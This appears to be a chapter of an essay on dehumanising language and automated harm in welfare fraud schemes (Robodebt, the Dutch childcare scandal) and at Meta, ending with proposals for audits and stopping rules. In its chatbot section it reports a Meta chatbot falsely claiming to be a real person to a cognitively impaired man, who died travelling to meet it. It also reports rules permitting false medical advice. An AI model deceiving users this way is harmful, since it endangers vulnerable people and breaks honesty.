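The welfare agency usually called recipients "customers". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deliberately wrote "recipient" instead, according to an internal summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A business has to please its customers, so the agency's word was more respectful than "case" or "cheat", but it evidently did nothing to protect people from false debts. One of the commission's 57 recommendations is that the agency avoid language that adds to the shame of receiving support.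 That may be worth doing for the recipients' sake, but the agency's use of "customer" suggests that polite language won't make officials stop a bad scheme.

Some officials did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the errors she was seeing. Government lawyers had written about the law, so managers had warnings both from them and from someone who handled people's files, but neither was enough to stop the scheme. Taylor understood the harm better than most, but she had no power to end the scheme, so her case can't show whether a minister who saw recipients as she did would have acted sooner.

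### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. If it later decided that a parent had broken the rules, it could demand a whole year's benefit back, even when the parent had only filled in a form wrongly or failed to pay a small part of the cost. Families often ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

The benefits office also used a computer model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for how likely they were to contain mistakes. Staff examined those with high scores by hand. According to Eerste Kamer (2024), a document from the upper house of the Dutch parliament, a 2022 analysis found that one of the model's indicators, called "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number (BSN), had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for checking were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

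The model was not to blame for the whole scandal, because people made the decisions to correct or stop benefits, under a very harsh law. The same document says that officials used the scores for more than choosing files to check, including in joint work with other agencies. But the accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint work had not directly led the office to correct or stop anyone's benefits.

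People also singled out families by nationality. DutchNews (2021) reports that the tax office admitted to picking out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because of their dual nationality. This is a much clearer sign of distrust than a high score, because the office treated a second nationality as a reason for suspicion, whereas a clerk who checks a family because a model chose it may know nothing about them.

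A parliamentary committee investigated the affair in 2020. It concluded that the parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong", and that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had played a part, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The committee did not examine whether singling out dual nationals had been legal. Parliament then set up a fuller inquiry, in which witnesses had to appear and gave their testimony under oath.

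### Fraudsters and data

The second inquiry comes closer than any other official investigation described here to blaming dehumanisation. In its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' committee concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their own inhumane treatment of citizens. It added that the government had failed to see that "there is a human being behind every piece of personal data".

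The committee's description fits mechanistic dehumanisation well, but it is based on what the government did with people's data. The committee did not measure how officials saw those people. An agency that shares personal records carelessly will seem to have forgotten the people behind them, whatever its staff think.

The inquiry has better evidence about the word "fraudster". Dutch law and practice no longer distinguished deliberate fraud from mistakes, so people who made small mistakes counted as "fraudsters". Reinier van Zutphen, the national ombudsman, told the committee that "the government sees the citizen as a fraudster" and that it used the word for anyone who made a mistake (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023).

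Calling people frauds probably served mainly to blame them. An official who called a mother a fraud for forgetting a signature could believe she deserved to lose the money. The committee therefore recommends, among other things, that the benefits system define its terms clearly, so that people who make mistakes no longer count as frauds.

Those in charge had warnings. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, concluded in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly towards a group of parents whose benefits it had stopped, and that it should compensate them. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation for these parents that year. The office did not follow Palmen's advice at the time.

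Palmen worked for the same organisation as the people she criticised, and she wrote about parents who had been wronged, while others wrote about suspected fraud. This is the closest the Dutch case comes to a comparison between officials who used different language. But her job was also different, because she had to judge whether the office had followed the law and did not have to deliver savings from tackling fraud.

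### Money, courts and distrust

Both welfare agencies had a financial reason to find debts. Robodebt started as a budget measure, so cancelling it would have left a gap in the government's accounts. In the Netherlands, the committee found that agencies had to justify anti-fraud work with business cases that counted recovered money as a return. This gave them an incentive "to look for more fraud, even where none existed".

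If money was the motive, the harm was instrumental. Rai and colleagues found that people were more willing to do this kind of harm when they saw less of a mind in the victim, so money and dehumanisation could both have contributed. But money also explains why the agencies worked so hard to find people who had received too much. Dehumanisation doesn't, because an official who was merely indifferent to claimants would have had no reason to look for them.

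Dutch administrative courts upheld the harsh repayments for years, although the committee found that the judges knew the results were devastating. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019. Until then, a Dutch official who carried on could honestly say that the judges agreed with him. Australian officials could not say the same once the tribunal had begun to reject debts based on averaging. They avoided a final legal opinion against them by leaving the law firm's advice in draft.

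The timing also best fits the loss of legal cover. In Australia, averaging ended soon after the government's own senior lawyer called it unlawful, although ministers had not begun to talk about recipients with more respect. Similarly, when Milgram had two experimenters disagree in front of each participant, every participant stopped. The tribunal's decisions had less effect, perhaps because they came from outside the government and each settled only one person's debt.

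Officials in these two countries had much less to fear from their superiors than officials in Xinjiang, who risked prison. An Australian public servant who displeased a minister might lose a promotion. Escalation of commitment may have mattered too, because stopping would have forced ministers who had promised savings to admit that much of the money was not owed.

In the Netherlands, repayments seem to have become less harsh without officials coming to see citizens differently. The committee wrote in 2024, more than four years after the highest court had changed its position, that the government's blindness to its inhumane treatment of people was "still there" and that it could all happen again. Dehumanisation might still have made officials slower to act. An official in Canberra who pictured an unemployed woman opening a letter that said she owed A$5,200 might have insisted on a proper legal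 opinion in 2015, when the Australian scheme was still a pilot.

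## How do online platforms describe the users they moderate?

The Australian welfare agency called people "customers", and the Dutch government called some people "fraudsters". Social media companies mostly call people "users", and their staff rarely insult users in the internal documents that have become public. But moderation software turns posts and accounts into scores and rates, which could make it easier to forget the people behind them. The most detailed evidence concerns Meta (called Facebook until 2021), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and other companies may behave differently.

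### Thresholds, rates and strikes

People post far more than a platform's staff can read, so a program called a classifier estimates how likely each post is to break the rules. The company chooses a confidence threshold, and the program removes any post that scores at or above it.

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 comments, of which 400 break its rules. The classifier scores 100 comments at 80% or more, and 90 of these break the rules. It scores another 200 between 40% and 80%, of which 120 break the rules, and another 300 between 25% and 40%, of which 96 do. The remaining 94 are among the 9,400 comments with lower scores.

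| Threshold | Comments removed | Removed by mistake | Rule-breaking comments left up | Precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 10 | 310 | 90% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 300 | 90 | 190 | 70% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 600 | 294 | 94 | 51% | 1.0% |

Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of removed content that broke the rules. Its *Prevalence* defines prevalence as the share of all views that were of rule-breaking content. The table assumes that people view every remaining comment equally often. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% cuts prevalence by two-thirds, so a manager who looked only at prevalence would see an improvement, but mistaken removals rise from 10 to 294.

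Meta began publishing the precision of its moderation only in 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026, so roughly one in 11 of its actions on Facebook was a mistake. That is close to the 90% accuracy that Israeli analysts found for Lavender, though losing a post is a much smaller harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure for late 2025, when the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be right, because the first divides mistakes by removals and the second divides them by all posts. But people post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongly removed items.

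Meta also counts strikes against each account. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, most first violations on Facebook bring a warning, a seventh strike stops the person from posting for a day, and a tenth stops her for 30 days. If she doesn't appeal against a mistaken removal, the strike can stay on her record.

Describing harm as a rate is not necessarily dehumanising. A hospital's death rate also leaves out individual patients, and doctors use it to save lives. No experiment has tested whether such rates make moderation staff less restrained. A more obvious problem is that a rate can measure the wrong thing. Meta calculates prevalence as if harm were proportional to views, so a lie that 50 neighbours read before they attack a man counts for less than a rude joke that 1,000 strangers scroll past.

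### Myanmar

In 2014, false reports of a rape spread on Facebook and set off a fatal riot in Myanmar. The Irish Times (2025) reports on a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, who writes that the posts stayed up for hours because staff had trouble reaching the one Burmese speaker in the Dublin office. She adds that hundreds of officials were responsible for China at the time.

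Facebook had many warnings over the next few years. The founder of a technology hub in Yangon told Reuters that he and others had contacted the company "many dozens" of times to show that its systems for removing hate speech didn't work. A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that those systems had difficulty reading Burmese script because of how screens often display the fonts.

In 2017, about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled an army crackdown. Reuters' *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) identifies more than 1,000 posts, comments and images that attacked the Rohingya and other Muslims. It quotes one post from the height of the violence, whose writer called the Rohingya "non-human" dogs and wanted to destroy their race.

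This is blatant dehumanisation, but it came from people who used Facebook, and no similar language by Facebook's own staff has come to light. The company failed to remove such posts. NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar* reports that, the day after the Reuters investigation, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow" and said it was hiring more Burmese speakers and investing in better detection. Later that year it published BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Facebook had paid for the assessment, but BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, kept control of the contents. Facebook (2018) accepted the finding that it hadn't done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

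The lack of Burmese speakers explains why the posts stayed up, but not why Facebook hired so few of them after years of warnings. Wynn-Williams alleges that managers were "deeply unconcerned" about Myanmar, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Facebook whistleblower alleges “careless” management failed Myanmar*. Such indifference would fit mechanistic dehumanisation, but it also has a commercial explanation. Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012, so the country can't have been much of a market when Facebook first needed staff there. BSR later found that the company also lacked people who could read antisemitic posts in some of the smaller European languages, and executives presumably didn't regard the speakers of those languages as less than human. The evidence for understaffing is strong, but the evidence that Facebook held Burmese people in contempt, or was even unusually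 indifferent to them, comes largely from one memoir.

### Palestinian posts in 2021

During the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Meta was suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended an independent investigation, and Meta commissioned BSR to carry it out.

BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It also found signs that more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew had stayed up. It concluded that there was unintentional bias, in which a rule or practice that looks neutral affects some people more than others, but found no evidence that Meta's staff were hostile to any ethnic or religious group or had deliberately treated one worse.

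- Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and posts in that dialect may have gone to reviewers who did not understand it well.

- The number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. It had lost some of its Hebrew speakers just before the crisis.

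- American law forbids material support for listed terrorist organisations, and the lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. One of them, Hamas, also governed Gaza. Meta made no exception for praise of what such a group did as a government, so a favourable remark about public services could bring a severe penalty.

- An employee of an outside contractor, working from an American government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. People had mostly used it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

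These causes are specific and believable, and only the legal one depends much on assumptions about what Palestinians are like. But BSR looked for hostility, so it would not have flagged a manager who never thought about Palestinians at all. BSR also relied partly on information from Meta and had no data on whether Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules more often.

### The filters of October 2023

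Hateful comments surged again after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Meta cut the minimum classifier score for removing a comment from 80% to 40% in the region, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. When abusive comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. A Meta spokesperson said the company needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere because more comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

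Some of Meta's Muslim employees were angry. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), an extract from the Journal's report, quotes one who wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed". Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally everywhere. In defending the company, the spokesperson assumed that equal treatment means leaving about as much abuse online in each place. The employees could fairly reply that it means giving an innocent comment the same chance of staying online wherever its author lives.

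In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% catches 96 more rule-breaking comments and removes 204 more innocent ones. Meta's real results may have been better, or worse if its classifiers did misread the Palestinian dialect. Managers could have made this choice without thinking any less of Palestinians, because they had a lot of real abuse to deal with and a threshold they could change quickly.

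Meta told the Oversight Board that it had lowered its thresholds for removing content from both Israel and Gaza, in all languages, because it was putting safety first. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* records that Meta also withheld strikes when it automatically removed copies of banned videos, so that people who had shared them to condemn the attack would not lose their accounts. Meta had evidently considered the people affected. But the lower thresholds were meant to be temporary, and Meta had still not restored the old ones more than two months after the attack.

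### "Palestinian terrorists"

That same October, Instagram's automatic translation began inserting the word "terrorist" into some profiles that combined the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". It rendered one harmless profile in English as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*.

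Meta apologised and fixed the fault, but six days later it had still not publicly explained the cause. Two researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology suspected the software's training text, since people often write about Palestinians and terrorism together online. Their explanation is compatible with that of an internal investigation, which blamed hallucinations by a machine-learning system (output with no basis in the original text), according to The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023).

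If the researchers were right, the software repeated a prejudice it had learned from human writing, which nobody at Meta needed to share. The company also stopped this harm quickly, declaring the fault a "site event", its term for a problem that staff must fix at once. The mistranslation was obvious and deeply embarrassing, and correcting it probably cost little.

Meta was much slower to act on BSR's advice. In November 2024, more than two years after the review, it began sending Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect. Meta (2025) counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. The company dropped a proposal to measure how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without that measurement, Meta could report that hate speech is steady overall even if attacks on one group were rising sharply.

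### Scam advertising

Jeff Horwitz, who worked on the Journal's report about the filters, later moved to Reuters. In 2025, he and his colleague Engen Tham wrote Pulitzer Prize-winning articles describing internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertisements. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles and Meta's replies.

| What Reuters found in the documents | Meta's reply |
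|---|---|
| Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and the true figure was lower |
| It banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers more | Higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly less revenue |
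| In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| A special team halved the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads, from 19% to 9%, and then Meta disbanded it | The team was always temporary, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted more effort against scams everywhere |

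By mid-2025, the Chinese share had risen back to about 16%. Meta said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

The 95% threshold for banning an advertiser is much higher than the 25% threshold for removing comments from Palestinian areas. Some difference is reasonable, because banning a business is more serious than removing a comment. But Meta also loses money when it bans an advertiser, and hardly any when it removes a comment. The strikes follow a similar pattern, since a small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

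The language in the documents is bland. In 2022, Meta rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and treated them as a bad "user experience". This is euphemistic labelling, because the same phrase could describe a confusing menu. Managers later aimed to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. That aim mentions harm, but it treats harm as a quantity to hold steady and leaves out the victims.

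Horwitz describes how someone took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for Canada's air force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before it acted. Her experience was fairly typical, since Meta's safety staff had estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. They hoped to reduce this to 75%.

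Some Meta employees wrote plainly about the problem. Staff wrote of newly approved Chinese agencies, "We are seeing harm". One employee started a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", which colleagues praised. But when Reuters checked five of the advertisers named in one report, two were still active more than six months later. When another employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners behind many of the banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

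That answer is open about the motive, and events in Taiwan support it. Regulators there told Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96% over the year, although in Meta's own tests in places with such rules, the immediate drop in scam ads was at most 29%. Doing nothing had become more expensive, but Meta had no new reason to think better of Taiwanese people. Its software showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, and staff noted that the harm would move there too.

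The documents therefore support money and legal risk as the main explanation. The harm from scam ads is instrumental, since Meta's only gain from a victim's loss is the advertiser's fee. Impersonal language might have made that harm easier to accept in exchange for the fee, but the documents can't show whether it did.

### "User", "customer" or "person"

In a 2006 essay, Don Norman, a leading writer on design, objected that the word "user" depersonalises people. He also rejected "customers" and proposed that designers simply say "people". In a 2012 memo, Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter who was then running the payments company Square, told Square's staff to say "customers" instead of "users".

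Neither man had evidence that a different word leads to different decisions, and no published experiment seems to have tested this on designers or safety staff. The scam documents give some reason to doubt Dorsey's proposal. Meta's paying customers are its advertisers, so "customer" would describe a scammer who buys ads better than it would describe his victim. Robodebt also harmed people who were called "customers".

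The word "user" leaves out anyone who doesn't use the product. A Rohingya villager without a phone could lose his home because of what other people wrote on Facebook, but a company that measures only its users' experience would not count him.

### Chatbots and the people they harm

The Pulitzer Prizes also reprints Horwitz's articles on Meta's rules for its AI chatbots. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed false medical advice, on the grounds that no policy required information to be accurate. They did not forbid a chatbot to tell people it was human.

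In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey with cognitive impairment from a stroke, packed a bag to visit Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot he had met on Facebook Messenger. He had told the chatbot about his stroke and repeatedly asked whether it was real. It said it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later. Four months after his death, the chatbot was still inviting people on dates. Meta declined to comment on his death.

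No internal document in these articles shows how Meta's staff described Wongbandue, so there is no direct evidence that they dehumanised him. Current and former employees blamed Meta's desire to keep people talking to its chatbots. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

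The rule about children is harder to blame on impersonal language, because it uses the word "child", not "user" or "minor account". Few words are more likely to make a reader think of someone who needs protection, but the staff who reviewed the rule approved it. Meta deleted it after Reuters asked about it, and said it had been a mistake and inconsistent with company policies. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and play romantic roles with adults.

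## What should a review process do about it?

The Meta staff who reviewed the chatbot rules read the word "child" and approved the rules anyway, so a deployer that wants to stop harmful systems sooner can't rely on careful wording. It could try to change how reviewers see affected people, through plainer words, case histories or testimony. It could also change the process so that a harmful system is stopped regardless of how reviewers feel. Researchers have tested some ways of getting professionals to see people as individuals, with mixed results. Fixed stopping rules and outside oversight have less experimental support, but they more directly address what went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands.

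### Photographs on medical scans

Radiologists, like fraud officials, make important judgements about people they may never meet. In 2008, Yehonatan Turner, a trainee radiologist in Jerusalem, arranged for a photograph of the patient to appear when his colleagues opened certain CT scans. *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes him on the importance of approaching the patient "as a human being and not as an anonymous case study".

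*The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (Turner and Hadas-Halpern, 2008) reported that all 15 radiologists felt more empathy after seeing the photographs. The researchers also chose 30 scans with incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, and showed them to the same radiologists three months later without the photographs. This time, the radiologists did not report the incidental findings in 80% of the scans.

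The Daily Herald called this the "most eye-popping result", but the result probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers had picked scans in which a radiologist had already found something, so the second reading could only match the first or fall short. Radiologists who reread a scan sometimes leave out something they reported the first time, with or without a photograph.

*Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (AuntMinnie, 2008) describes a fairer comparison, in which Turner randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups. Radiologists read 32 scans first with a photograph and later without, 38 in the reverse order, and 26 twice without one. They noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without, about a third fewer. Their reports were also longer with a photograph (59 words against 46), whether they saw it at the first or second reading, so boredom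 with old scans can't explain the difference. The article gives no results for the 26 scans read twice without a photograph, which would show how much two readings of the same scan differ even when neither includes one.

More findings do not necessarily mean better care. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* points out that many incidental findings are harmless cysts or benign tumours, and that proving them harmless can require more scans and a biopsy and cause a good deal of worry.

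*Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024), a much larger study than Turner's, analysed 60,543 reports on head and neck scans. Radiologists were less likely to recommend further imaging when the patient's electronic record displayed a photograph (odds ratio 0.85). That would lower a 7.5% chance of a recommendation, the study's average, to about 6.4%. In Turner's study, photographs were associated with more recommendations. The two studies counted different kinds of recommendation, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a hospital could hardly use them to predict what effect photographs would have.

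The larger study was also observational, and patients with a photograph on file may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers did not know whether fewer recommendations made care better or worse. Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?* quotes their suggestion that a photograph may make the decision "more subject to personal feelings", which is not clearly an improvement.

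The best evidence for photographs is that they help radiologists notice when an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient, which has little to do with empathy. In *A multiobserver study of the effects of including point-of-care patient photographs*, 90 radiologists compared pairs of chest X-rays, some of which included an X-ray swapped in from another patient. Radiologists who had photographs caught 23 of 30 swaps (77%), compared with 9 of 29 (31%) for those without. Both groups took about a minute per pair. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) describes how a hospital in Atlanta adopted the method. One photograph there showed which toe had a diabetic ulcer, so the radiologist knew where to look for infected bone. Three of its seven authors were affiliated with Camerad Technologies, which may have given them a reason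 to favour the method.

These photographs helped because they contained facts that the X-rays lacked. A short case history could help a fraud official in the same way. If the program flagged a woman because she had changed address twice, the history might record that the council had moved her out of a flooded building. Even an official who felt nothing for her could then see that the flag was wrong. A photograph of her would mainly show her race, age and sex, which are bad reasons to freeze a payment or to restore it.

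### Plain wording and word bans

*Use of a simulated patient case and structured debrief* describes labelling a patient "non-compliant" as a form of dehumanisation. Two of its authors, both physicians, had noticed that trainee doctors often used the label for refugees. Refugees may miss treatment because they have no transport or insurance, or because nobody at the clinic speaks their language, and the label hides these reasons. If a doctor writes "missed two appointments because there was no bus" instead, the next doctor can see which problem needs fixing.

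A fraud office could replace "failed to respond" with "did not answer a letter that went to her old address". This would be worth doing even if it didn't affect anyone's empathy, because the longer phrase is more accurate and points to a fault in the agency's records.

Banning words is riskier. Officials might write "families" because the style guide requires it, but still think about claimants as they did before. Investigators would also lose evidence, since the Dutch inquiry learned a good deal from the government's use of "fraudster". A better rule would let officials choose their own words but require every error report to state how many people the system harmed and what happened to them.

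General appeals to principle are unlikely to do more. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, cites research which found that ethical principles had no significant influence on technology developers' decisions. He also cites studies which found that professors of ethics behave no better than other people. He proposes that organisations cultivate virtues such as care and responsibility in the people who build AI. That may be sensible, but an agency would need evidence that training can produce these virtues before relying on them to protect claimants.

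### Case histories and testimony

The identified-victim experiments give little reason to expect that one family's story will change an official's decision. The article and video about Russian soldiers did lower support for war crimes, but that support was measured only by questionnaire.

Case histories can also mislead, because people sympathise more easily with those who are familiar or whose suffering is vivid. An auditor who looks for the most moving of 800 wrongly flagged people will probably pick a young mother with a sick child over a rude man of 55 with a criminal record. If the official then orders a fix for households with children, the man's payment stays frozen. The auditor can avoid this by drawing perhaps five people at random from everyone the program flagged and putting their histories beside the totals. Some of the five may be real fraudsters, and the official should know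 about them too, since a pause would let them keep the money longer.

Researchers have not settled how much such biases affect professionals. The 2024 photograph study found no clear evidence that a photograph's effect depended on the patient's race, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a substantial difference.

Affected people can also speak for themselves, and they know things that no file contains, such as the interest on a loan they took out to replace a missing payment. An agency would have to invite them while the system is still running. Australia's royal commission heard from bereaved mothers only after Robodebt had ended. We have little direct evidence on whether such contact changes decisions. In a survey reported in *Using Photographs to Bring Dignity to Patients and Help Clinicians Find Meaning*, intensive-care staff said that pictures of patients in their normal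 lives helped them see what they were working towards, but their comments don't show that anyone received different treatment.

Testimony can harm the people who listen to it. *Influence of medical humanization on patients’ attribution in negative medical situations* notes that health workers may use dehumanisation to relieve exhaustion. *Identifying Elements of Patient-Centered Care in Underserved Populations* cites Haque and Waytz's argument that dehumanisation is sometimes useful in medicine, because a doctor has to look at the body as a mechanism to make a diagnosis and hold back empathy to carry out a painful treatment. They suggest training staff to recognise when empathy helps and when it hinders.

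A clerk who reads 50 distressing files a week and can't change the program might protect himself in the same way and end up colder than before. It therefore makes more sense to show testimony to the few people who can stop the system, when they have to decide, than to expose the whole office to it every day.

### One model and two memos

Suppose a similar agency uses a model to score 100,000 people and freezes the payments of the 2,000 the model flags. Its auditors check all 2,000 and find that 800 had done nothing wrong. They report this as "0.8% false positives" in one version of their memo and as "800 people lost their income" in another.

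Both statements are true, since 800 is 0.8% of 100,000. But the first divides the mistakes by everyone the model scored, most of whom were never in danger of losing anything, so a reader might conclude that the model is more than 99% accurate and leave it running. Neither statement includes the most useful figure, which is that 40% of the flags were wrong (800 out of 2,000).

Now suppose the agency had adopted a rule before the launch that an auditor must check 200 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand every month. If more than 5% are wrong, meaning 11 or more, the program pauses. At an error rate of 40%, the auditor should find about 80 mistakes, and would rarely find fewer than 67 or more than 93. The program would therefore pause whether the auditor writes about false positives or lost incomes, and whether the official pities or despises the claimants. The auditor would also have to check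 only a tenth of the files.

The next table gives the chance of a pause after a single audit, at several true error rates.

| Share of the 2,000 flags that are wrong | Mistakes expected among 200 | Chance that the program pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | About 3% |
| 5% | 10 | About 41% |
| 10% | 20 | About 99% |
| 40% | 80 | Practically 100% |

The rule works well when a system is clearly bad or clearly good. Near the threshold, luck decides, and a larger sample would help.

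Someone still has to choose the threshold, and contempt or indifference can influence that choice as easily as a later decision. Lavender, with an error rate of about 10%, would almost certainly have failed the 5% rule, but the officers who approved it would be very unlikely to have chosen that rule. A 5% threshold may be too strict for a program that only delays a payment by two days, and it is far too lax for one that leads to arrests or air strikes.

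A percentage limit also allows more errors as the number of people flagged grows. An agency that flags 200,000 people could wrongly freeze 10,000 payments and still meet a 5% limit, so it also needs a limit on the number of people wrongly affected.

Officials who want to keep a program running can get around such a rule. They might count a claimant as correctly flagged because she made a trivial error on her form, as the Dutch government did when it treated small errors as fraud. They might replace the random sample with the strongest cases, or raise the threshold after a bad audit and say the change will last only until the backlog is clear. The agency should publish the threshold and the definition of a wrong flag before the launch, and require anyone who overrides the rule to explain why in a signed statement.

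A pause also has a downside, because 1,200 of the 2,000 flags in this example were correct. To keep catching fraud, the agency could let the model continue flagging claims and have clerks check each one before they freeze anything.

### Who can stop the system, and who answers for it

A stopping rule is of little use if the people who gain from the system decide whether to apply it. Both the Dutch and the Australian agencies had a financial reason to keep their systems running. An inspector who reports to someone else, and whose budget doesn't depend on the money recovered, has less to lose from a pause.

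An outside reviewer needs the power to halt the whole program, as well as independence. The Australian tribunal was independent, but it could cancel only one person's debt at a time. A reviewer with that power may pause programs too readily, since they get the blame if a system harms someone but not if a pause lets fraud through. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer order an immediate pause and give the agency a fixed time to contest it, with the program off in the meantime.

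The review process should also make one named official personally responsible for each decision on whether to stop a system. In the 1975 shock experiment, people who decided alone gave weaker shocks than people who decided as a team. Hagendorff makes a similar point about AI, where complex technology and large organisations make it hard to say who did wrong. Naming one official should reduce this diffusion of responsibility.

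But an agency can easily name the wrong person. Devitt (2022), writing about military AI, warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for the failures of a system they barely controlled. In Devitt's account, someone deserves blame only if she understood the situation, was able to intervene and was free to do so. A clerk with 20 seconds for each flag meets none of these conditions very well, so the agency should name the person who can switch the program off.

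She should not be the person who championed the system, because stopping it would mean admitting her own mistake. Naming one person as responsible should also not excuse everyone above her. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford's argument that militaries tend to blame a few bad individuals for civilian deaths that their own rules and procedures made predictable.

The named official can learn about harm between audits from appeals. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 flagged people appeal and 150 win. The agency then knows that at least 7.5% of its flags were wrong, which is above the 5% limit. The real figure is probably higher, because people who are ill, frightened or poor at the language often don't appeal. For the same reason, a low number of appeals wouldn't show that the program is accurate. The agency will only learn from appeals if somebody adds them up, because an office that treats each one as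 a separate dispute can lose 150 times without noticing that the program is at fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of these remedies legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives public benefits, so the invented fraud program would probably count. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, such as Lavender or Maven, and content moderation isn't on the high-risk list. Robodebt might also have fallen outside the Act, because it did simple arithmetic and may not have met the Act's definition of AI.

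For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, and can stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. An agency that gave the job to a junior clerk who could not overrule his manager would have trouble meeting this requirement.

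According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, deployers must also suspend a system and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think that it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. This duty is stronger than any that bound Robodebt's managers. But the Act sets no numerical threshold, and the deployer makes the first judgement about whether there is a risk. An official who reads "0.8% false positives" may honestly conclude that there isn't one. An agency could close this gap by writing its own threshold into its procedures, so that 11 mistakes in 200 automatically count as a reason to suspend.

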